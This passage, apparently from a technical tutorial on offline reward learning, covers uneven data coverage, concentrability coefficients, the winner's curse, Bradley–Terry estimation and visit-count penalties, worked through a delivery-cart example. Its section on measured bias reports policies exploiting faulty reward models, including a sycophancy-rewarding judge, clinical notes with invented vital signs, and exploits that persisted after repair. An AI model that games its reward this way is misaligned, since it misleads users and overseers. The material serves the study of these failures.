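# Uneven data coverage in offline reward learning, and penalties on rarely visited state-action pairs

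## Fixed datasets, visit counts and coverage

Offline reward learning infers a reward function, a numerical score for behaviour, from a fixed dataset of records about what people want. Some records show a competent person doing a task, and others show which of two options a person judged better. A second stage then optimises behaviour against the learned reward. Researchers have applied the method to robots and games, and AI companies use it to train large language models on human comparisons of answers.

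Such records never cover all situations evenly. A few situations appear thousands of times and others once or not at all, so the learned reward is well supported for some and close to a guess for others. Choosing actions to maximise a guessed reward can lead to very poor choices. A common remedy is to subtract from each estimate an amount that grows as the number of observations falls. The terms for stating this exactly come from reinforcement learning, the study of how to choose actions that earn reward over time.

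### States, actions and occupancy

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step, a system in state $s$ takes an action $a$ and receives a reward $r(s,a)$. The probability of each possible next state depends only on $s$ and $a$. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$.

As an example, a delivery cart shuttles between two states, a depot and a shop. From either one, it can take the main road or a shortcut to the other. A trip is worth 0.6 by the main road and 0.4 by the shortcut, which is bumpy and breaks things. A learner using the cart's records doesn't know these values in advance. Each combination of a state and an action available there is a state-action pair, so the cart has four.

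The value of a policy from a given state is the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a cart that always uses the main road has value $0.6/(1-0.9) = 6$.

A policy's occupancy measure is the share of discounted time that it spends on each pair:

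$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr{}_\pi(s_t=s,\,a_t=a)$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to one. Suppose the cart is equally likely to start the day at either end. It changes ends at every step, so under any policy it spends half its time at the depot and half at the shop. The "shortcut-out" policy goes out by the shortcut and comes back by the main road. Its occupancy is 0.5 on (depot, shortcut), 0.5 on (shop, main road) and zero on the other two pairs.

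Occupancy turns the value of a policy, averaged over starting states, into a weighted sum of rewards:

$$J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$$

For the shortcut-out policy this gives $10 \times (0.5\times 0.4 + 0.5\times 0.6) = 5$. Overestimating the reward for taking the shortcut from the depot by 0.1 raises the estimated value of this policy by 0.5, but does not change the estimate for the main-road policy. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives these definitions in full, along with the theory of how much data each kind of learning problem needs.

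### What "offline" rules out

An online learner that is unsure about the shortcut can send the cart down it and record the result. An offline learner has only the log. The usual reason for accepting this limitation is that the environment includes people, and learning from logs of normal operation avoids experimenting on them. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, mention clinical trials, recommendation systems and online education, where no good simulator of the patient or the student exists and an untrained algorithm's early experiments would affect real people.

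The same restriction applies when the data are human judgements. In the online form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as Chen and colleagues describe it, the current policy writes new answers, somebody compares them, and the comparison joins the dataset. In the offline form, the dataset is complete before learning starts. If it doesn't show whether one style of answer is better than another, the learner cannot request more comparisons.

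The visit count $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the dataset contains action $a$ in state $s$, and the behaviour policy is the policy used to collect the dataset. Suppose the cart's log holds 1,000 trips by a driver who took the shortcut on 2% of trips from the depot and never from the shop. The counts are then 490 for (depot, main road), 10 for (depot, shortcut), 500 for (shop, main road) and 0 for (shop, shortcut).

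### Demonstrations and comparisons

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from demonstrations. The dataset consists of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions, from an expert whose behaviour the learner assumes to be optimal or close to it. No rewards appear in the log. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning*, take $N$ trajectories of length $H$, count how often each pair occurs at step $h$, and use those counts to estimate the expert's occupancy:

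$$\hat d_e(s,a) = \frac{1-\gamma}{N}\Big(N_0(s,a) + \gamma\,N_1(s,a) + \dots + \gamma^{H-1}\,N_{H-1}(s,a)\Big)$$

In this setting the visit counts, suitably discounted, are the learner's whole picture of what the expert does.

An IRL problem never has a unique answer. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, point out that a reward of zero everywhere makes any expert optimal. The target in recent theory is therefore the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour is optimal. For the cart, both roads lead to the same place, so an expert who always uses the main road is optimal exactly when the main road's reward is at least the shortcut's at each end. Rewards of 0.6 for the main road and 0.4 for the shortcut satisfy this, as do 0.6 and −1.

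Comparisons carry a different sort of information. The usual assumption about them is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a language model the state is a prompt $x$ and the action is a whole response $y$, and the model gives the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ as

$$\Pr(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

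Two options with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. If the rewards differ by 1, the higher-reward option has a 73% chance of being preferred. The cart's main-road and shortcut trips differ by only 0.2, which gives 55%, so a single comparison of the two roads is weak evidence. When people compare whole trajectories, each trajectory's reward is the sum of the rewards along it. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) studies this setting.

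The standard way to fit a reward to such data is maximum likelihood, which selects the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. With $y_+$ for the winner of each comparison and $y_-$ for the loser:

$$\hat r = \arg\max_r \sum_{(x,\,y_+,\,y_-)} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_+) - r(x,y_-)\big)$$

This formula depends only on differences in reward, so adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a given prompt changes nothing. No number of comparisons can determine that constant.

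### Why some pairs are rare

A larger dataset does not by itself make coverage even, because both kinds of data have the unevenness built in.

In plain offline IRL, the expert is also the behaviour policy. A good expert avoids bad actions, so the better the expert, the narrower the dataset. A perfect driver's log would contain no shortcut trips, however many days it covered. Kim and colleagues note that reward estimates can be inaccurate wherever the expert's occupancy is small. In *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021) place datasets on a scale from pure expert data to data collected deliberately to cover everything, including actions that no satisfactory policy would ever take. Human demonstrations belong near the expert end. The offline setting of Zhao and colleagues leaves some room to avoid this narrow coverage, because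 another policy may do the driving while the expert only indicates what the right action would have been. Someone then has to collect the extra data, which includes driving on the bad roads.

A comparison dataset contains few examples of responses that the policy generating them rarely produces. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026), each sample consists of a prompt, two independent responses from a reference policy, and a label for the winner. The reference policy is typically the language model before this stage of training. If that model writes a certain kind of answer once in ten thousand attempts, then 50,000 comparisons, which contain 100,000 answers, will include about ten examples of it. Annotators can't change this because they only rank the answers they are given.

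Comparison data must also pair each response with an informative alternative, because comparisons determine only differences in reward. If ten shortcut trips were compared only with one another, the data would not show whether the shortcut is better than the main road. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) therefore defines coverage for a pair of policies, one for each side of the comparison, whereas work on observed rewards needs only one.

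### Measuring coverage

Coverage is always coverage of something: it describes how well the dataset represents the pairs that a given policy would visit. Write $d^D(s,a)$ for the share of the data that falls on a pair. The concentrability coefficient of a policy $\pi$ is the largest ratio between its own occupancy and the data's:

$$C(\pi) = \max_{s,a}\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^D(s,a)}$$

By convention, 0/0 counts as zero, and a positive number over zero counts as infinity. The coefficient is never below 1, because both sets of shares add up to one, and it equals 1 only when the two sets are identical. The ratios for the cart and the shortcut-out policy are as follows.

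| State-action pair | Visit count | Share of data | Occupancy of shortcut-out policy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| depot, main road | 490 | 49% | 0% | 0 |
| depot, shortcut | 10 | 1% | 50% | 50 |
| shop, main road | 500 | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| shop, shortcut | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

So $C = 50$, because the policy would spend half its time on a pair that makes up one hundredth of the data. For the main-road policy, the coefficient on the same log is $0.5/0.49$, or about 1.02, which is close to the best possible value of 1.

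Single-policy concentrability requires only that $C(\pi)$ be finite, and preferably small, for one policy of interest, usually the optimal policy but possibly any policy the learner is meant to match. All-policy concentrability requires one finite bound on $C(\pi)$ that holds for every policy. The cart's log does not meet this requirement, because a policy that returns from the shop by the shortcut has a ratio of $0.5/0$. If the driver had taken the shortcut on one of the thousand trips, the all-policy coefficient would be 500.

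Early theory mostly assumed all-policy coverage, a demanding condition. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, gives the example of Go, where almost every position is reachable under some policy, so the data would have to include almost every position. Collecting data uniformly at random technically satisfies the condition, but the coefficient then grows with the number of states. Jiang and Xie describe a case where the coefficient is large for any dataset. The environment is a tree in which each action leads down a different branch, so each path is a separate policy. With $A$ actions and $H$ steps, there are $A^H$ endings. At least one ending receives at most $1/A^H$ of the data, so the policy that reaches it has a coefficient of at least $A^H$. With two actions and 20 steps, this is more than a million.

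Rashidinejad and colleagues built their analysis on the single-policy coefficient $C$ instead, and much of the later theory follows them. It equals 1 for pure expert data if the expert is the policy to match, and it rises as the data includes more actions the expert would not take. In Ren and Xie's guarantee for learning from whole-trajectory scores, the number of trajectories that suffices for a given accuracy grows in proportion to $C$, so it is fifty times as large at $C = 50$ as at $C = 1$. Their result for comparisons depends on $C$ in the same way.

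A maximum is a blunt summary, however, because one badly covered pair fixes the number for the whole environment. For offline IRL, Zhao and colleagues require only an average. They add up the ratios over all pairs and all $H$ steps, then divide by $H$ and by the number of states $S$:

$$\frac{1}{HS}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{s,a}\frac{d_h^\pi(s,a)}{d_h^D(s,a)} \le C^\star$$

The subscript $h$ marks shares at a single step. In the cart example, the shares are the same at every step, so the sum over pairs is always $50 + 1 = 51$. Dividing by the two states gives 25.5, about half the worst-case figure.

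The gap between the worst-case and average ratios widens quickly in larger environments. If 99 shops replace the single shop and share its traffic equally, while the depot stays as it was, the worst-case ratio is still 50. The average, $C^\star$, is now $(50 + 99)/100 = 1.49$, which looks like excellent coverage, although the policy still spends half its time on 1% of the data. The average is low partly because it is divided by $S$, so a value of $C^\star$ means little without the number of states. In the guarantee of Zhao and colleagues, the number of trajectories scales with $S$ times $C^\star$, and that product has risen from 51 to 149. The average form is still useful, because the corresponding bound of Rashidinejad and colleagues contains $S$ times the worst-case ratio, which would be 5,000.

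The average also behaves oddly on pure expert data. Zhao and colleagues set $C^\star = 1$ when the expert is both the behaviour policy and the policy to judge. Every ratio is then 1, so the sum counts the pairs that the expert uses. The formula gives exactly 1 if the expert reaches every state at every step and has a single action for each. An expert who alternates between two equally good roads at both ends scores 2, even though the data match the expert's behaviour exactly.

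Jiang and Xie discuss a different average, which weights each ratio by the time the policy spends on the pair. For the shortcut-out policy it is $0.5 \times 50 + 0.5 \times 1 = 25.5$, the same as the figure from the IRL formula, because the policy divides its time equally between the two states. With 99 shops, the two figures differ. The time-weighted average stays at 25.5 because the policy still spends half its time where data is scarce after the shop is split up.

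Normally, none of these coefficients can be computed from a dataset alone. As Jiang and Xie observe, $C(\pi)$ depends on the occupancy of $\pi$, which depends on how the environment responds to actions that the log may barely contain. The coefficients can be computed for the cart only because its map is known. Such coefficients are mostly used in theorems, to measure how hard a learning problem is. The visit count $N(s,a)$ can be computed directly from the log, and practical corrections for thin coverage in small environments start from it.

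## How rare visits bias learned rewards and policies

Estimates from a few visits are noisy, but their errors average out to zero. Choosing the option with the highest estimate introduces bias, because that option tends to be overestimated. The largest errors occur at the state-action pairs with the fewest visits.

### Choosing the highest estimate

Suppose a log covers 21 actions, each of which either succeeds or fails. One action succeeds 60% of the time, and the log contains 1,000 trials of it, so its estimated success rate is close to 0.6. The other twenty succeed 50% of the time, and the log contains five trials of each. Any one of the twenty has a chance of 6 in 32 of succeeding at least four times out of five, which gives it an estimate of 0.8 or more. The chance that this happens to at least one of them is

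$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{6}{32}\Big)^{20} \approx 0.98$$

A learner that picks the highest estimate will therefore almost always pick one of the worse actions. The highest estimate averages 0.89, but the chosen action succeeds only half the time. With 500 trials of each of the twenty, the learner would make this mistake in fewer than 1% of such logs.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for its size. When a learner picks the best-scoring of $K$ candidates, the score exceeds the true value by an average of

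$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores, $\kappa_K$ is the number of standard deviations by which the best of $K$ draws typically exceeds the mean, and $h^2$ is the share of the variance that comes from real differences between candidates. The twenty actions are equally good, so $h^2$ is zero. Their scores have a standard deviation of 0.22, and $\kappa_{20}$ is 1.87 for normally distributed scores, so the formula gives 0.42, while the exact figure is 0.39. Extra trials help by shrinking $\sigma$ and raising $h^2$. Extra candidates make the problem worse, and a language model has an enormous number of possible answers.

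Underestimates also do harm. If one of the twenty actions had a true success rate of 90% but failed in two of its five trials, the learner would pass it over, and nobody could detect the mistake from an offline log.

Reward estimates for rarely visited actions can be wrong because of systematic bias as well as chance. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) built a synthetic refugee-placement problem in which no policy could do better than random assignment. They chose placements with a fitted model, then used model-based methods to estimate the benefit. The estimated employment gains were around 60%, although the true gain was zero. One cause they identify is regularisation, a standard technique that pulls estimates towards zero where data is thin. If a rare action's true reward is well below zero, this makes the action look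 better than it is. The error barely affects accuracy on the historical data, which contains few such cases, but it becomes serious when a new policy chooses such actions more often. In their analysis, neither high accuracy on held-out data nor using separate samples to choose and evaluate the policy removes the problem.

### Errors that spread through values

When actions have consequences, an error at one rare pair also distorts the values of well-recorded pairs that lead to it. In the simplest approach for small environments, which Jiang and Xie call certainty equivalence, the learner estimates each pair's reward and next-state probabilities from the log and treats those estimates as exact. The estimated value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards is then

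$$\hat Q(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} \hat Q(s',a')$$

The sum over next states carries errors backwards, and the maximum inside it repeats the selection problem at every state.

Suppose the delivery cart can also take a ferry from the shop to an island where trips are worth 2 each, so arriving there has a value of 20. The crossing itself earns nothing. The ferry reaches the island one time in ten and otherwise strands the cart for good, at a value of zero. The ferry's true value is $0.9 \times 0.1 \times 20 = 1.8$, well below the 6 from using the main road forever. If the log contains only one crossing and it succeeded, the ferry's estimated value is $0.9 \times 20 = 18$.

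The error of 16.2 also inflates the value estimates of earlier steps. Taking the main road from the depot to the shop and then the ferry appears to be worth $0.6 + 0.9 \times 18 = 16.8$, but its true value is about 2.2. The log holds 490 main-road trips from the depot, enough to estimate that trip's reward and destination accurately, yet the estimated value is still 14.6 too high. Discounting shrinks the error by a tenth per step, so it is still about 2 twenty steps before the ferry. If an environment has twenty such ferries and the log records one crossing of each, there is an 88% chance that at least one of those crossings was lucky.

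The same mistake can corrupt an inferred reward. An expert who always leaves the shop by the main road is optimal only if the ferry is worth no more than 6. If the learner's model assumes the ferry always arrives, the inferred value of the island can be at most $6/0.9$, or about 6.7, which excludes the true value of 20. With the correct transition probability, the limit is about 67. More demonstrations from the same expert would not help because, as *Reward Compatibility* (2025) points out, they give no basis for estimating transitions in parts of the environment the expert never reaches.

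### Demonstrations: frequent actions look good

Likelihood-based IRL adds its own bias. Its most common form, maximum-entropy IRL, assumes that a demonstrator chooses actions with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$, where the inverse temperature $\beta$ measures how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. The learner fits the reward by maximum likelihood.

Suppose a careful driver leaves the depot ten times by the main road, and careless drivers leave it ninety times by the shortcut. Both roads lead to the shop, so only their rewards matter. With $\beta = 1$ for everyone, the fitted rewards satisfy

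$$\hat r(\text{shortcut}) - \hat r(\text{main road}) = \ln\frac{90}{10} = \ln 9 \approx 2.2$$

The true difference is 0.2 in favour of the main road. A log with 1,000 careful trips and 9,000 careless ones would lead to the same wrong answer, but it would appear more certain.

A natural reply is that the learner should trust poor demonstrators less. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, prove that this does not remove the error. Their example has one state and two actions, of which $a_1$ is better. Rewards are non-negative and add up to 1, so the gap $\Delta = r(a_1) - r(a_2)$ lies between −1 and 1. A good demonstrator chooses $a_1$ with probability $1-\delta$, for some small $\delta$, and $m$ poor demonstrators always choose $a_2$. Each comes with a declared limit on how far from optimal it may be. The estimator converts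 these limits into fixed inverse temperatures, $\beta_g$ for the good demonstrator and $\beta_b$ for the poor ones, and maximises

$$L(\Delta) = (1-\delta)\log\sigma(\beta_g\Delta) + \delta\log\sigma(-\beta_g\Delta) + m\log\sigma(-\beta_b\Delta)$$

The function $L$ is concave, so if its slope at some point is zero or negative, no maximum lies to the right of that point. Take any $C$ between 0 and 1. At $\Delta = -C$ the slope is at most

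$$\beta_g\,\sigma(\beta_g C) - m\,\beta_b\,\sigma(-\beta_b C)$$

The first term is fixed and the second grows with $m$. With enough poor demonstrators the expression is negative, and every reward that maximises the likelihood then puts $a_2$ ahead by at least $C$. Making the good demonstrator closer to perfect doesn't change this.

Few poor demonstrators are needed. If both inverse temperatures are 1, three are enough for any $C$ below 1. If the estimator instead uses a tenth of that inverse temperature for the poor demonstrators, $\beta_b = 0.1$, fifteen produce a gap of 0.9. Fitting the temperatures along with the reward would not help in this example either, because once there are two poor demonstrators, treating them as experts and the good demonstrator as random explains the data better than the reverse.

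The dataset contains the right answer. The good demonstrator's declared limit alone rules out any reward that puts $a_2$ ahead by more than $\delta/(1-\delta)$, which is about 0.01 when $\delta = 0.01$. The likelihood fit loses this information because it adds all the demonstrators into one total.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues also tested the effect on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, which had to write out chains of calls to five arithmetic tools. Each of up to five demonstrators used one tool correctly and made dummy calls for the others, so with all five present, four of the five misused any given tool. The score learned by maximum-entropy IRL ranked a fully correct answer above a nearly correct one 32.3% of the time, whereas a score that treated all answers alike would have done so 50% of the time. Their grid-world tests showed a similar pattern.

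### Unchosen actions and unvisited states

A zero in the visit count has two possible meanings, and likelihood methods respond to them differently. For the cart, with $\beta = 1$, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to a single reward is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(s,a)} = N(s,a) - N(s)\,\pi_r(a \mid s)$$

where $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the state and $\pi_r$ is the policy that the current reward implies. In the original log, the driver left the shop 500 times by the main road and never by the shortcut. If training starts from equal rewards, the slope is $500 - 250 = 250$ for the main road and $0 - 250 = -250$ for the shortcut. Training pushes the shortcut's reward down, and keeps doing so. *BiCQL-ML* (2025), an offline IRL method, has a likelihood step of this kind, which raises expert actions above their alternatives.

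In a state that never appears in the log, both terms are zero, so training leaves the rewards there at their initial values, or at whatever values a neural network happens to produce. The expert's behaviour elsewhere sets only a loose upper limit on these rewards, like the 67 for the island, because the expert would have gone there if the reward were high enough.

The downward push on unchosen actions helps when a good expert has visited a state hundreds of times, but after one visit it is mostly noise. If an expert reaches a junction once and takes one of two equally good roads, maximum likelihood estimation makes the other road look infinitely worse.

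### Comparisons: one win, unbounded reward

Comparison data has the same weakness. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward advantage of $d$ gives a win probability of $\sigma(d)$, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of $d$ is the logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses.

| Record against one opponent | Fitted reward advantage |
|---|---|
| 600 wins in 1,000 | 0.41 |
| 9 wins in 10 | 2.2 |
| 99 wins in 100 | 4.6 |
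| 1 win in 1 | no finite value |

In the last row, the log-likelihood is $\log \sigma(d)$, which keeps rising as $d$ grows. An option with one lucky win therefore outranks an option with 99 wins in 100. In practice training stops at some point, so the reward learned from that single judgement is finite, but its size depends on how long training ran.

Such lucky wins are common. If the rare option's true reward is 0 and its opponent's is 1, the rare option wins a single comparison 27% of the time. With twenty such options, each compared once, the chance that at least one wins is 99.8%. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) traces both overfitted reward models and the resulting bad policies to uneven data coverage. It proves that for any dataset size there is a three-action problem in which the policy that maximises the learned reward picks a worthless action with probability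 at least 9%.

If each comparison is drawn as an arrow from winner to loser, a unique, finite estimate exists exactly when one can follow arrows from every option to every other. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, credit this condition to Ford in 1957. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) explains that the condition fails if any option or group of options wins every comparison with the rest.

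Even when the estimate is finite, the data determine the difference between two options only if a chain of comparisons connects them. Han and colleagues measure the strength of a chain by treating the comparisons as an electrical network, in which $m$ comparisons between two options act as a wire with resistance $1/m$. The main term of their error bound grows with the square root of the resistance between two options. Suppose annotators compared A with B 100 times and B with C once. The resistance is 0.01 between A and B and 1.01 between A and C, so the bound's main term is about ten times as large for A and C. Another thousand comparisons of A with B would hardly change the main term for A and C.

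Correct labels can still produce a wrong ranking. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues give a second example with three actions, of which $a_1$ is best. A perfect demonstrator, who always takes $a_1$, beats a poor one, who always takes $a_3$. Two other demonstrators, who take $a_2$ 95% of the time and $a_1$ otherwise, also beat the poor one. All three judgements are correct, but if rewards must be non-negative and add up to 1, the maximum-likelihood fit gives the whole reward to $a_2$ and none to $a_1$. This happens because $a_2$ accounts for most of the winning demonstrators' behaviour and no comparison sets $a_1$ against $a_2$.

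Training a policy directly on comparisons doesn't avoid the coverage gap. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that skips the separate reward model, depends on the ratio between the probabilities of the two compared responses. Suppose a model gives three responses probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the data compare only the first two, whose best-fitting ratio is 3 to 1. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 fit this ratio, but so do 0.03, 0.01 and 0.96, although nobody judged the third response. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove that DPO has no guarantee of finding the best policy unless the data cover the responses of all policies.

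### Reward extrapolation error

Preference datasets for language models often have only one labelled pair per prompt. If the learner stored a separate reward for every response, the preferred response in each pair would have an unbounded advantage over the rejected one, and the data would not determine the reward of any other response. Reward models are useful because a neural network generalises from one prompt and response to others, but this generalisation also introduces error.

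In *CLARE*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023) use the term "reward extrapolation error" for cases where a learned reward explains the demonstrations but misrepresents the task in situations they did not cover, leading to poor policy behavior there. They attribute this error to partial coverage combined with flexible reward models, which can assign many different rewards away from the data. The lack of observed rewards and the ambiguity of IRL make it worse.

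Answer length shows how this can happen. Suppose all the compared answers are between 100 and 300 words long, and each extra hundred words in that range adds 0.2 to the true reward. A reward model that extends this linear trend will rate a 2,000-word answer 3.4 above a 300-word one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this means people would prefer the longer answer 97% of the time, but real readers might find it tedious. More comparisons of short answers would make the estimated slope more precise without showing whether the trend holds for long ones. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reports that users tend to prefer longer answers and that reward models pick up this bias.

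The learned reward for a rarely visited state-action pair can be too high or too low, but policy optimisation favours the pairs where it is too high. *SR-Reward* (2025), which learns a reward from demonstrations alone, includes a correction for overestimated rewards on states and actions far from the expert's.

### Measured bias in recent experiments

Researchers usually measure the effect as a gap between the learned reward's score and the score from a more trusted reference. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, explain why the gap can open so suddenly. They model training as multiplying the probability of each output by $e^{\lambda r}$, where $r$ is the output's score and $\lambda$ is the strength of optimisation, and then rescaling. Suppose 3.1% of outputs are bad, with a true reward of −1, and a faulty judge scores them +1. Good outputs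 correctly get 0. Averaged over typical outputs, the judge's error is only 0.06. With $\lambda = 4$, the bad share becomes

$$\frac{0.031\,e^4}{0.969 + 0.031\,e^4} \approx 64\%$$

In one experiment, a language model answered trivia questions after a user had voiced belief in a wrong answer. Before optimisation, the model was wrong 3.1% of the time. Another copy of the model judged the answers, with instructions to reward agreement with the user. Optimising against this judge at $\lambda = 4$ raised the error rate to 37.7%. The researchers then corrected the judge wherever they had a true label. With 256 labels on typical outputs, the error rate was still above 33%, because 97% of those labels fell on answers that were already right. When they instead labelled the same number of outputs from a distribution that produced wrong answers half the time, the error rate fell to 2.1%.

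This setting allowed only two answers per question, so the researchers could calculate the optimised policy exactly. This isolates the effect of coverage but leaves out much of real training. In their second experiment, they trained a model to write clinical notes from consultation transcripts. The judge rewarded complete documentation and so overrated notes with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure that nobody had mentioned. At the start, 1.6% of notes contained three or more inventions. When the researchers revised the judge's instructions using eight typical notes and trained the model against the revised judge, the share rose to 19.8%. When they instead used eight notes from a distribution that favoured rarer outputs, it fell to 1.0%. A stronger language model, not a physician, supplied the reference scores in this test.

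Adding data on known failures may not be enough to stop a policy from exploiting a reward model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes an attempt to repair a reward model by expanding its original set of about 30,000 comparisons with about 15,000 more that targeted exploits from earlier training. The policy trained against the new reward model still exploited it, mostly in new ways.

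Thin coverage can also limit a policy when the reward is sound, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the policy sometimes produces. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026), a diagnostic model whose demonstrations included no high-risk emergencies never chose emergency treatment in any sampled trajectory. A model trained on 30% of the emergency demonstrations chose it in 21% of samples. Even for that model, further training did not reliably restore the missing behaviour, and could instead strengthen easier habits such as asking fewer questions. Only 14 of the 200 test cases were high-risk, so a model that failed all of them could still score 93% overall.

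## The visit-count penalty when rewards are observed

The penalty is simplest when the log records a reward for every action, as in the example of 21 actions that succeed or fail. The learner replaces each estimate with a low value that is still plausible given the data, then picks the action with the highest such value. This value is close to the estimate for an action with 1,000 trials and far below it for an action with five.

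### A lower confidence bound from Hoeffding's inequality

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average is likely to stray from the truth. For $n$ independent outcomes between 0 and 1, with true mean $\mu$ and observed average $\hat\mu$,

$$\Pr(\hat\mu - \mu \ge t) \le e^{-2nt^2}$$

The learner is about to search for the largest of $A$ estimates, so it needs a limit that holds for all of them at once. If each action has at most a $\delta/A$ chance of breaking its limit, the chance that any of them does is at most $\delta$. Setting $e^{-2nt^2} = \delta/A$ and solving for $t$ gives the penalty:

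$$b(a) = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(A/\delta)}{2N(a)}}$$

Statisticians call $\hat\mu(a) - b(a)$ a lower confidence bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every action's true mean is at or above its bound. Halving the penalty takes four times as many trials. The number of actions matters much less because it appears inside a logarithm. With 21,000 actions instead of 21, the penalty is only 46% larger.

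At 95% confidence, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\ln(21/0.05) = 6.04$. The penalty is then 0.055 for the action with 1,000 trials and 0.78 for those with five. The well-tried action scores about $0.60 - 0.055 = 0.545$. A rare action that succeeded in all five trials scores only 0.22, so the learner chooses the well-tried action regardless of how the rare actions' trials turned out. Without the penalty, the learner almost always chose one of the worse actions.

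The penalty also lowers the scores of rare actions that are good. If one of the twenty had a true success rate of 90%, its score after five straight successes would still be only 0.22. At an observed average of 0.9, it would need about 24 trials before its score passed 0.545. Five trials can't show whether an action is good. An action with a 90% success rate succeeds five times in a row 59% of the time, but among twenty actions that succeed half the time, at least one does so in 47% of logs.

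Online learning algorithms add the same quantity to the estimate to encourage exploration, instead of subtracting it as a penalty. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, describe their penalty as this bonus with its sign flipped.

### The guarantee for a single choice

To say how good the chosen action is, the learner needs estimates that are neither too high nor too low by more than $b$. This two-sided version replaces $A$ with $2A$ in the logarithm. Let $\hat a$ be the chosen action and $a$ any other. Then

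$$\mu(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat\mu(\hat a) - b(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat\mu(a) - b(a) \;\ge\; \mu(a) - 2b(a)$$

The middle step holds because $\hat a$ has the highest score. The chosen action therefore falls short of any alternative by at most twice that alternative's penalty, and no other action's penalty affects this bound. In the example, the chosen action falls short of the well-tried one by at most 0.12. For an alternative with five trials, the bound is 1.64, which is too large to be informative when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

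Chen and colleagues show how much this changes with a two-action example. One action has mean reward 1 and supplies all but one of the $N$ records, while the other has mean 0 and supplies the last. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1, picking the higher average loses at least 0.075 on average, however large $N$ becomes. For large $N$ the loss is about 0.16, the chance that the single record of the bad action exceeds 1. Coverage of the best action could hardly be better, since its concentrability coefficient is almost 1. With the penalty, the loss is at most

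$$4\sqrt{\frac{C\,\ln(4A/\delta)}{N}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, once $N$ is at least $8C\ln(2/\delta)$. Here $C$ is the coefficient of the best action, and the learner doesn't need to know it. Chen and colleagues credit this result to Rashidinejad and colleagues.

### Subtracting the penalty at every step

When actions have consequences, the learner subtracts a penalty at every state-action pair each time it updates a value. For rewards that are never negative, this pessimistic value iteration repeats the update

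$$\hat Q(s,a) \leftarrow \max\Big\{\hat r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,\hat V(s') - b(s,a),\; 0\Big\}, \qquad \hat V(s) = \max_a \hat Q(s,a)$$

until the values settle, and then takes the action with the highest $\hat Q$ in each state. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, 66 rounds bring every value within 0.01 of its limit. If $b$ depends only on the visit counts, the penalty amounts to lowering the entries of the reward table before planning, which leaves the planning problem as convex as it was.

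Consider the ferry that reached the island on its only recorded crossing. To keep the arithmetic short, take the value of the island (20) and of being stranded (0) as known, and suppose a single trip reveals its own reward exactly. That leaves five pairs, two at the depot and three at the shop, and one unknown for each: the value of wherever the trip leads. After discounting it lies between 0 and 18, so the two-sided Hoeffding penalty at 95% confidence is

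$$b(s,a) = 18\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2\times 5/0.05)}{2N(s,a)}} \approx \frac{29.3}{\sqrt{N(s,a)}}$$

With one crossing, the penalty is 29.3, more than the estimate of 18, so the ferry's value drops to zero. The update at the depot uses this value, so the lucky crossing no longer inflates the estimate for the road to the ferry.

### Why only the comparison policy's coverage matters

The guarantee for a single choice extends to sequences of choices. Suppose the penalty is valid, meaning that at every pair it is at least as large as the error in the estimated update:

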